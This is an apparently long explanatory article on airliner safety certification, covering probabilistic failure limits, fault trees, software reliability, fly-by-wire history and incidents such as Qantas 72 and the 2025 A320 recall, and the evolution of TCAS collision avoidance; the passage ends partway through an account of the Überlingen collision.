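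An example in the FAA's guidance shows the effect. A hidden fault develops four times in a million hours and has an exposure time of 1,000 hours, so analysts assume a 4 in 1,000 chance that it is present. The other failure occurs once in 10 million hours, or a 1 in 4 million chance on a flight of two and a half hours. The chance of both on that flight is therefore one in a billion. The design still does not comply with the new rule, because a 4 in 1,000 chance of the hidden fault is too high. Checking for the fault every 250 hours would lower that chance to 1 in 1,000.

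The revision also brought engine installations under 25.1309, so that hazards would not be missed in gaps between the rules for different systems. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in May 2010, but EASA did not adopt them until January 2020, and the American rule did not take effect until September 2024.

### Why testing cannot show it

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To have 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, engineers need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives T = ln 20 ÷ r, or nearly 3/r hours.

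| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft, 3,000 hours a year | 10,000 aircraft, 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 year | About an hour |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 years | About 4 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10,000 years | 1 year |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 million years | 100 years |

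A flight-test programme of a few thousand hours can therefore support only the top row. One failure during the run raises the requirement for the bottom row from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Strictly, any change to the design also restarts the count, since the hours already flown are evidence about the old version.

The same calculation applies to a single catastrophic condition and to a whole aircraft. A fleet that has flown 30 million hours without an accident caused by its systems has only just met the target of one in 10 million for all its systems together, and by then airlines have been carrying passengers on it for years.

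### Fault trees

Engineers avoid the problem by testing parts. They can measure the failure rate of a power supply that breaks once in 10,000 hours, because 100 of them running on a bench will produce about one failure every 100 hours. A fault tree then combines the rates of the parts into a rate for the whole system. The analyst puts the failure condition at the top, asks what could cause it, and works down until each branch ends in a component with a known failure rate. The analyst adds the probabilities of faults that could each cause the failure alone, and multiplies the probabilities of faults that must happen together to cause it.

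The analyst also looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to produce the event at the top. If a catastrophic event has a cut set with only one fault, the design breaks the rule against single failures.

The very small numbers come from this multiplication. Downer traces the idea of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was thinking about how to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer, which made the whole more reliable than any of its parts. Downer argues that redundancy then also let engineers demonstrate, by calculation, a level of reliability that no laboratory could measure.

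### Two channels and a common cause

A system might have two channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours and can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in every 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power cut, they will fail together once in 10,000 × 100 hours, or once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often.

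| Arrangement | All failures independent | 1 failure in 100 has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in a million |
| Three channels | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10 million |

Adding a third channel makes it 10,000 times less likely that all the channels fail independently, but it barely reduces the chance that a common cause disables them all. Better components help somewhat. For three of the original channels to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, no more than one channel failure in 100,000 could have a common cause.

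By the same 3/r rule, confirming that by observation would take 300,000 channel failures with no shared failure among them. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that is 3 billion channel-hours. The analysis still depends on a number that can't be measured, now in one branch of the fault tree instead of at the top, and engineers have to estimate it by judgement.

Past failures give reasons to be careful with that judgement. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after it had glided down out of the cloud. Downer writes that the industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that powered its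 flight controls, although each system had its own pumps and fluid reservoir.

The FAA describes three kinds of analysis for finding shared causes of failure. Zonal analysis covers equipment installed close together in one part of the aircraft. Particular-risk analysis covers outside events such as fire, bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. Common-mode analysis covers mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several channels. These analyses work only for causes that somebody thinks of. The industry had dismissed the possibility of a triple hydraulic failure on the ground that "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not happen. The FAA's 2024 guidance uses the same words for the few single failures that a manufacturer may leave out of its analysis, and it does not allow the manufacturer to support that claim with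 a probability calculation.

Redundancy also requires a mechanism that detects when a channel has failed and switches to another. If designers duplicated this mechanism, the duplicates would need another mechanism to manage them. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the FAA which conceded that some of these mechanisms are single points of failure that "just have to work correctly".

### Software has no failure rate

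A fault tree needs a failure rate for each part, and nobody has a software failure rate that regulators trust. A mistake in a program causes trouble only when certain inputs trigger it, and every identical copy of the program contains the same mistake. In June 1996, the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had produced a number too large for it to handle, and both guidance computers shut down for the same reason.

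For airliner software, the FAA accepts a standard called DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA publishes. It assigns each piece of software one of five levels, based on the worst failure condition that an error in it could contribute to, and each level has a list of objectives for planning, reviewing and testing.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
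|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, with every possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | The written requirements only |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

For example, suppose an autopilot must disconnect if the pilot presses the button, or if its channels disagree while the aircraft is below 500 feet. At Level B, the tests need one case in which it disconnects and one in which it stays engaged. At Level A, they must also show that the button, the disagreement and the height can each change the result while the other two stay the same. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this, if chosen well.

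No level corresponds to a number of failures per hour, and analysts do not enter a software failure rate in the fault tree. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason: methods of predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Some other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which recommends statistical testing of software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels.

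Working at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli examined the main proposals for measuring software against the aviation limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the aviation limit. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure is too few for a reliable estimate. They added that such systems were so expensive that testers could seldom run more than ten copies.

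They then considered whether engineers could predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as bugs are fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had fixed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had fixed six. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other five programs would also need tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

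Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could reach the target in 16 months. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to work out whether each answer was right. Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies would now get through 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But the inputs would then come from a simulator, which would include hazards such as volcanic ash only if its builders had thought of them.

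Finally, Butler and Finelli criticized the idea of having separate teams write different versions of a program so that the versions would not share mistakes. The arithmetic for two channels applies here too. No experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates, and experiments with several versions of the same program had already cast doubt on their independence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a billion hours after so short a test, that person must already have been almost convinced that the program was that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that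 good engineering practice and past experience add some confidence, but not nearly enough to close the gap. They concluded that nobody can demonstrate beforehand that airliner software meets the standard, though they did not claim that it falls short. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

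Ashmore (2014) argues against giving up on measurement altogether. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, considered the chance that a program has no faults at all. A program without faults never fails, so someone who is 95 per cent sure that a program is fault-free can put the chance of it ever failing at 5 per cent or less. By comparison, a catastrophic condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in a fleet's 90 million hours. This makes the goal look much easier to reach, but the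 95 per cent confidence needs its own evidence, presumably from the record of other programs developed to the same level.

### What engineers use the number for

Engineers who work with the standard generally reply that it was never meant as a prediction. The FAA states that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The figures apply only to hazards that can be analyzed statistically, such as worn-out parts, and experience showing that a failure can happen outweighs them. Vincent similarly describes safety assessment as qualitative processes supported by quantitative methods.

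In the examples above, the calculation for the two-channel system shows that a third channel is a waste of money until someone deals with the shared power supply, and the one for the hidden fault shows that 1,000 hours is too long to leave it. Both conclusions come from comparing one design with another, so neither depends much on whether the final figure is right to within a factor of ten.

This defence is weaker when a regulator relies on the total to approve something new. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) begins by observing that the expensive analyses behind such claims "are so often wrong". He does not blame this on wickedness or on regulators captured by industry. Vincent, who defends the method, concedes that no systematic process checks whether an assessment's assumptions still hold over an aircraft's working life, although investigators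 may reopen the assessment after an accident.

The FAA says it keeps the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is evidence about the whole method, including the ban on single failures and the engineers' judgement, and it applies best to new aircraft that resemble the old ones. Downer's later explanation of airliners' reliability starts from how little manufacturers change their designs. For new systems without adequate data, the FAA asks for extra margin in the analysis or the design. The manufacturer can relax some of that margin, for instance by making checks less frequent, once the aircraft has flown enough to justify the change.

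## How did fly-by-wire controls reach airliners, and what has failed since?

Regulators approved fly-by-wire for airliners without a measured failure rate for its software. By then, engineers had moved electrical controls in steps from test aircraft to fighters, then to the less critical surfaces of airliners, and finally to the main controls. NASA flew the first aircraft to depend on a digital flight-control computer in 1972, and the Airbus A320 entered airline service with digital controls in 1988.

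### From test aircraft to airliners

The first electrical systems were analogue, with a varying voltage representing the position of the stick. The Avro Canada Arrow, a fighter that first flew in 1958, had one, with a mechanical backup. Fighter designers had a strong reason to go further because a slightly unstable aircraft turns faster. A pilot cannot correct such an aircraft quickly enough by hand, so it needs a computer that adjusts the tail many times a second.

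NASA took an F-8 Crusader, a Navy fighter, removed the linkage between the stick and the control surfaces, and installed a guidance computer from the Apollo Moon programme. Neil Armstrong, then a NASA official, had suggested that computer because it had already been proven in space. Gary Krier made the first flight on 25 May 1972. The aircraft had only one digital computer, so three analogue channels served as backup.

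From 1976 the F-8 flew with three digital computers of the type chosen for the Space Shuttle. Engineers could then practise having the computers compare results, drop a faulty one and carry on, as an airliner's would need to. The F-8 also helped to solve a problem peculiar to digital control, which is that a computer works in cycles and so responds slightly late. In October 1977 the Shuttle prototype *Enterprise* began to rock as it landed, because the pilot was correcting movements that had already changed. Engineers added delays to the F-8's software and found that an extra tenth of a second or so could cause the same oscillation near the runway. NASA then gave the Shuttle a filter to suppress it. The F-8 made some 210 flights before the programme ended in 1985.

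| Aircraft | Date | Flight controls | What it established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avro Arrow | First flight 1958 | Analogue, mechanical backup | Electrical signals can control a fast jet |
| NASA F-8 | First digital flight 1972 | Digital, analogue backup | An aircraft can fly on a digital computer with no mechanical linkage |
| F-16 | First flight 1974 | Four analogue channels, no mechanical backup | An air force can operate such an aircraft routinely |
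| Concorde | Passenger service 1976 | Two analogue channels, mechanical backup | Regulators will accept electrical control with passengers aboard |
| Airbus A310 | Passenger service 1983 | Digital control of spoilers, flaps and slats | Digital computers work on an airliner's secondary surfaces |
| Airbus A320 | Passenger service 1988 | Digital, very limited mechanical backup | Digital computers can run an airliner's main controls |
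| Boeing 777 | Passenger service 1995 | Digital, very limited mechanical backup | A second manufacturer can do it with a different design |

The American military and Airbus systems developed largely separately. The French company Aérospatiale worked on Concorde's controls before designing those of the A310 and A320, and Airbus tried sidesticks and electrical controls on a Concorde and an A300 before it built the A320. A fighter's record is also weak evidence of how safe an airliner would be, because an F-16 pilot who loses the flight controls can eject. Concorde provided experience in passenger service, but the whole fleet flew only about 250,000 hours in 27 years, too few under the 3/r rule to support even the limit for a major failure condition.

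### Inside the A320

The A320's designers expected computers to fail and concentrated on stopping them from failing together. Two Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs) and three Spoiler Elevator Computers (SECs) control the main surfaces, and two more computers control the rudder. Different companies built the ELACs and the SECs, using processors from different manufacturers, and different teams wrote the software.

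Each ELAC and SEC has two halves, a command half that works out how far a surface should move and a monitor half that repeats the calculation with its own processor and program. There are therefore four separate programs across the two kinds of computer. When a pilot pulls back on the sidestick, the system works like this:

1. ELAC 2 normally handles the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Its two halves each calculate a position from the stick's signal.
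2. If the halves agree, hydraulic jacks move the elevators. If they differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, ELAC 2 gives up control.
3. ELAC 1 takes over. If it fails too, one of two SECs does the job.
4. If none of them works, the pilots can still move the horizontal tail with a trim wheel and steer with the rudder pedals, which is meant to keep the aircraft steady while they restart the computers.

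Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs applies here, so the variety reduces the chance of a shared mistake by an unknown amount.

Crews have very rarely needed the last step. In February 2018 a SmartLynx A320 lost all computer control of its elevators during a training flight at Tallinn. The pilots landed it using the trim wheel and the engines, and everyone survived, but the aircraft never flew again. Estonian investigators traced the loss to faults in a tail mechanism that both ELACs relied on and a weakness in the logic that should have transferred control to the SECs. This was another common-cause failure, and the differences between the programs did not prevent it.

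### Control laws and envelope protection

A control law is the rule that converts stick movement into movement of the aircraft's control surfaces. In the A320's normal law, pulling the stick commands a force, measured in multiples of gravity (g), rather than a particular elevator angle. The computers then move the elevators as needed to produce that force. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate.

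Envelope protection is a set of limits within the normal law. The most important is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. An A320 pilot who sees a hill ahead can pull the stick fully back and hold it there, and the computers will take the wing close to the stalling angle but no further. The bank limit of 67 degrees follows from the limit on force. In a level turn, the wings must produce lift equal to 1/cos(bank angle) times the aircraft's weight. At 67 degrees this is about 2.5 g, the load that the structure must withstand routinely.

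These limits depend on accurate measurements. Three units supply air data such as speed and angle of attack. If one unit's readings differ from those of the other two, the computers ignore it. If the remaining two then differ, the computers cannot determine which is right, as with the Trident's autopilot channels, and they hand more of the work back to the pilots.

| Law | Typical reason for it | Effect of the stick | Protection that remains |
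|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything works | Requests g in pitch and a rate of roll | Stall, bank, pitch attitude, overspeed and g limits |
| Alternate | Two air-data sources fail or disagree | Requests g in pitch; usually moves the roll surfaces directly | The g limit, plus a stall warning |
| Direct | Further failures, or lowering the landing gear in alternate law | Moves the surfaces in proportion | None, though warnings remain |

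A crew can therefore find that an aircraft that had always prevented stalls now allows them. Air France 447, an A330, dropped from normal to alternate law minutes before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

On the 777, Boeing instead kept control columns that look and move like those of older airliners. The controls resist a pilot who tries to exceed the plane's limits, but a crew that pulls hard enough can still do so. Each of the three main flight computers has three lanes that use different makes of processor. Boeing also considered using three separately written programs but settled on one, partly because the teams writing them had to keep asking the same systems engineers to clarify the requirements, which made their work less independent.

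Airbus argues that firm limits let a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance at once without breaking or stalling it. Boeing argues that the pilot should have the final decision in case the computers are wrong. Accidents have provided evidence for both arguments.

### Habsheim and Bangalore

The A320 had been in service for about ten weeks when one crashed in front of an air show crowd at Habsheim, in eastern France, on 26 June 1988. The Air France crew planned to fly past slowly at 100 feet with passengers aboard. They went down to about 30 feet with the engines idling, and the aircraft hit the trees beyond the runway. Three of the 136 people aboard died. Investigators blamed the low height and speed, the idling engines and the late application of power. The captain blamed the aircraft, but a French court convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

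The protection worked as its designers intended. With the stick fully back, the computers held the aircraft just short of a stall, but it did not have enough energy to climb and settled into the trees with its wings level. A separate function adds full power at high angles of attack, but it does not operate below 100 feet because it would interfere with normal landings.

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 approaching Bangalore descended with its engines at idle until it was too slow and too low. It hit a golf course short of the runway, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard. The autopilot system was in a mode that lets the engines idle during descent, probably because a pilot had turned the wrong knob when setting the descent. The Indian inquiry blamed the pilots for failing to notice the danger and push the throttles forward in time. Neither inquiry found that the flight-control computers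 had failed. In both accidents the pilots let the aircraft get too slow and too low, and at Bangalore they also misunderstood what the automation was doing.

### Qantas 72

On Qantas Flight 72, by contrast, the computers themselves flew the aircraft dangerously. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard when one of its three air-data units began sending bursts of wrong values. The autopilot disconnected. About two minutes later the nose pitched down sharply, throwing people who were standing or unbelted against the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the captain recovered from the descent. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost 400 feet. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia.

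The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) worked out how one faulty unit could mislead a system with three. The A330's flight-control computers calculated the angle of attack by averaging the first two units, and used all three for comparison. If one unit's value jumped away from the others, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds to let a brief glitch pass. They rejected a unit completely only if its error lasted. The faulty unit's spikes were too short for that, but when a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. The false reading was about 50 degrees and the true one about 2. Their average, roughly 26 degrees, would mean a deep stall, so the computers pushed the nose down.

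The program did what its designers had specified. Design assurance checks software against its requirements, and nobody had written a requirement for two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The unit itself was faulty. The ATSB concluded that its processor had at times sent out the values of other measurements labeled as angle of attack. Tests never reproduced the fault, and the investigators did not find the trigger. They considered radiation but lacked the evidence to confirm it.

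The ATSB counted three occurrences of this fault in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of that type, or about one in 43 million hours. At that rate, a laboratory running 100 units day and night would see the fault once every 50 years or so, on average. Two of the three occurrences, in September 2006 and October 2008, involved the same unit in the same aircraft. That would be very unlikely if all units were equally prone to the fault, so some were probably much more susceptible than others, which would make the average rate too low for those units and too high for the rest.

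Only one of the three occurrences pitched an aircraft down, in about 28 million flight hours by A330s and the closely related A340s. A single event in that many hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 5 million hours and one in a billion. By the third occurrence, in December 2008, Airbus had given crews a procedure for switching off a malfunctioning unit, and that flight returned to Perth without an upset. Airbus also rewrote the flight computers' calculation.

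Boeing's 777 had already had a comparable fault. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up by itself and slowed almost to a stall. Its single air-data unit contained several redundant sensors, but the software had not properly excluded an accelerometer that failed in 2001 and had started using it. The FAA ordered airlines to go back to an earlier version of the software.

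### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau, the BEA, says the descent lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened as control switched between ELACs, the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, according to the notice. JetBlue's mechanics replaced ELAC 2 after recorder data pointed to it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

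Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It told airlines that the weakness was in one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, when running software version L104. EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the structure and destroy the aircraft (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

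A high-energy particle that hits a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This does no lasting damage to the chip, but the program carries on with a wrong number. Daniels (2026), a software engineer who helped to write the DO-178C standard, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that this happens quite often at cruising altitude. Airliner memory usually corrects such errors, but that does not protect the numbers inside the processor, so designers rely on comparing channels. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues also stored three copies of every critical value, so the software could spot a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

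The A320's command and monitor halves should also have caught a flipped bit in one of them. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check, and that the software protected its critical data too weakly, but Airbus has released no further detail. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as a protection against loss of control in flight. The FAA had also issued an order over an earlier version, L102, after analysis showed that the nose of some A321s could rise too far in certain manoeuvres. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, said everyone was astonished that the makers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

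The cause is still unproven. The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026 called the ELAC's software design only a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open in May. EASA used the same words when it proposed a further directive in 2026. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring glitch when control passed between ELACs, and their lawyers point out that French experts named the switchover and did not mention radiation.

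That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the French notice relays preliminary data from the American authorities and predates Airbus's analysis, or at least doesn't reflect it. The two explanations are also compatible, since corrupted data in ELAC 2 could have caused both the pitch-down and the switch to ELAC 1. The allegation of a known glitch would matter more if evidence supported it, because there would then have been warning of the fault before anyone was hurt.

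### Exposure and the speed of repair

Airlines corrected most of the affected fleet in a weekend. The orders required the change before the next flight with passengers, and on 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed it. For most aircraft, the repair meant returning to the previous software, L103+. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) describes how a technician carried a data loader into the cockpit, connected it by cable and uploaded the older version. The FAA estimated that the work would take three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255, for about 550 American jets.

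That weekend, Airbus did not know in real time which aircraft had which software, and its alert did not list serial numbers, so airlines had to find out for themselves. At least one large airline had too few data loaders. Some older jets needed a new computer, though industry sources said there were fewer than the 1,000 first estimated. Colombia's Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December, while easyJet and Wizz Air finished the work without cancelling any flights.

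Diagnosis took 29 days, from the upset to the alert, while most of the changes took three. Airbus and the regulators acted on a link they had not proved, when the aircraft in the only known event had lost 100 feet of height. They could do this because airlines could load L103+, a trusted earlier version with its own service record, without waiting for anyone to write and certify new software. If the fault had been in every version since 1988, there would have been no sound version to go back to.

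A rare fault tends to appear sooner in a larger fleet. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours and each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. A fleet of 100 would take an average of 33 years to encounter it, while a fleet of 6,000 would fly 18 million hours a year and encounter it in under seven months on average. The larger fleet would match the flying hours of Concorde's entire career in about five days. But thousands of aircraft would already have the fault by the time it appeared.

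L104 was a recent release, and Daniels was surprised that an upset had followed so soon. The A330's flaw, by contrast, had gone unnoticed through about 15 years of airline flying. The A320's decades of safe flying gave little assurance about the part of the program that had just changed. Returning to L103+ restored a version with a better record but removed the protection that L104 had added. Daniels assumes that Airbus intends to bring that protection back in a version that radiation cannot upset.

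## How did collision avoidance improve through its own failures?

On 30 June 1956 a Douglas DC-7 and a Lockheed Super Constellation collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The crews were flying around bad weather and did not see each other. Airlines had begun work on a cockpit warning system the year before, and the collision pushed them and the aviation authorities to work faster. American airliners did not have to carry the resulting system, TCAS, until the end of 1993. Engineers have revised it several times since it entered service, mostly because airline flying exposed faults that trials had missed.

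### From the Grand Canyon to a law

The basic idea predates the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, credits it to John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation. In a 1956 paper, he proposed warning pilots based on the time left until two aircraft would be closest, rather than the distance between them.

Several manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They worked in staged encounters, but around busy airports they would have sounded so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped trusting them. In the mid-1970s engineers designed a system that used replies from the transponders aircraft already carried for air traffic control. After a Boeing 727 and a Cessna collided over San Diego in 1978, killing 144 people, the FAA took that design as the starting point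 for TCAS. Early units flew on two 727s in scheduled service, with displays that only trained observers, not the pilots, could see.

On 31 August 1986 a small Piper strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and hit an Aeroméxico DC-9. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft and 15 on the ground. Congress responded in 1987 by requiring TCAS on larger airliners, and from 30 December 1993 the rule covered jets and turboprops with more than 30 passenger seats in American airspace. TCAS alone might not have prevented the Cerritos collision, because the Piper's transponder did not report its altitude. The FAA also began requiring altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports.

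### How TCAS decides

TCAS sends radio queries about once a second. The delay before another aircraft's transponder replies gives the range, the change in range gives the closing speed, and the reply contains the altitude. Dividing range by closing speed gives the time to closest approach, assuming the aircraft are on a collision course.

Suppose two airliners 6 nautical miles apart are flying towards each other at 450 knots each. They are closing at 900 knots, so they will meet in 24 seconds. If one were overtaking the other at 60 knots, the same 6 miles would last 6 minutes. An alarm set at a fixed distance would come too late for the head-on pair or much too early for the overtaking one.

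Pilots call the initial alert a traffic advisory and the instruction that may follow it a resolution advisory. The instruction can be to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The time threshold for each alert depends on altitude.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Height separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 seconds | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 ft |
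| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 ft |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 ft |
| 20,000 to 42,000 ft | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 700 ft |

At cruising height, the head-on airliners would get the traffic advisory when they were 12 miles apart and the resolution advisory at 8.75 miles. By 6 miles the pilots should be climbing or descending. TCAS assumes that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react, then pulls up or pushes down at a quarter of a g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute. In 35 seconds that changes the aircraft's height by about 710 feet, more than the 600 sought. With only 24 seconds left, the same response would change it by about 440 feet, and TCAS would have to call for a faster climb.

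Dividing range by closing speed gives a poor warning when aircraft converge slowly, because a small turn could quickly bring them together. TCAS therefore uses (r − d²/r) ÷ v, where r is the range, v the closing speed and d a safety distance, which is 1.1 miles at cruising height. This correction changes the result by less than a second for the head-on pair. For aircraft 1.4 miles apart and closing at 60 knots, it reduces the result from 84 seconds to about 32, which is inside the 35-second threshold for an instruction.

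The aircraft must also be close in height, or soon to be. TCAS then calculates whether a climb or a descent would give more separation. It normally chooses the direction that gives more, avoids crossing the other aircraft's height if it can, and picks the gentlest instruction that gives enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, the unit that chooses first sends the other a message such as "do not pass above", and the other unit picks the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

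TCAS depends on working transponders. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both equipped with TCAS, collided over Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without the crew noticing, which made the jet invisible to the 737's TCAS and put its own TCAS on standby. All 154 people on the 737 died.

### What monitoring changed

| Version | In service | What earlier use had shown | Main changes |
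|---|---|---|---|
| 6.02 | 1990 | Trials in the 1980s led to gradual improvements | First version in regular use |
| 6.04 | 1992 | Alerts fitted badly with air traffic control | Smaller protected space; advisories start at a greater height |
| 6.04a | 1993 | Unnecessary alerts, mostly at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off | Logic revised to reduce them |
| 7.0 | 1999 | Monitoring found more room for improvement, including in how TCAS fitted with air traffic control | No instruction if the aircraft will pass well to one side; finer altitude tracking; reversals between two TCAS aircraft |
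| 7.1 | From 2012 in Europe | Crews misread one instruction, and reversals could fail | "Level off" instruction; better reversals |

Many of the early revisions were meant to reduce unnecessary TCAS alerts. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, 1,500 feet below another, will reach the same height in 30 seconds if it keeps climbing. Its crew may intend to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which is safe and routine, but TCAS has no access to the flight plan and may issue an alert anyway.

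Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing spoken instruction. In version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the crew should climb or descend less steeply, but the wording did not make clear that they should reduce their vertical speed. A EUROCONTROL project found 15 cases in French airspace during 2004 and 2005 in which pilots increased it instead. The replacement, "Level off, level off", sometimes calls for a larger change than necessary, but designers accepted that because pilots already know how to level off.

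### Suruga Bay and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided over Suruga Bay, off Yaizu. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing away from Tokyo, and Flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising towards it. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number, so the 747's captain began to descend. At about the same time, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

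The 747's crew stayed with the controller's instruction, and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The trainee's supervisor tried to intervene but addressed a flight that did not exist. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and manoeuvred hard, missing by about 135 metres. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747. The two aircraft carried 677 people, more than have died in any aviation accident.

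Seventeen months later the same conflict between controller and TCAS ended in a collision. Late on 1 July 2002 a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was flying over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was at the same height on a crossing path. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

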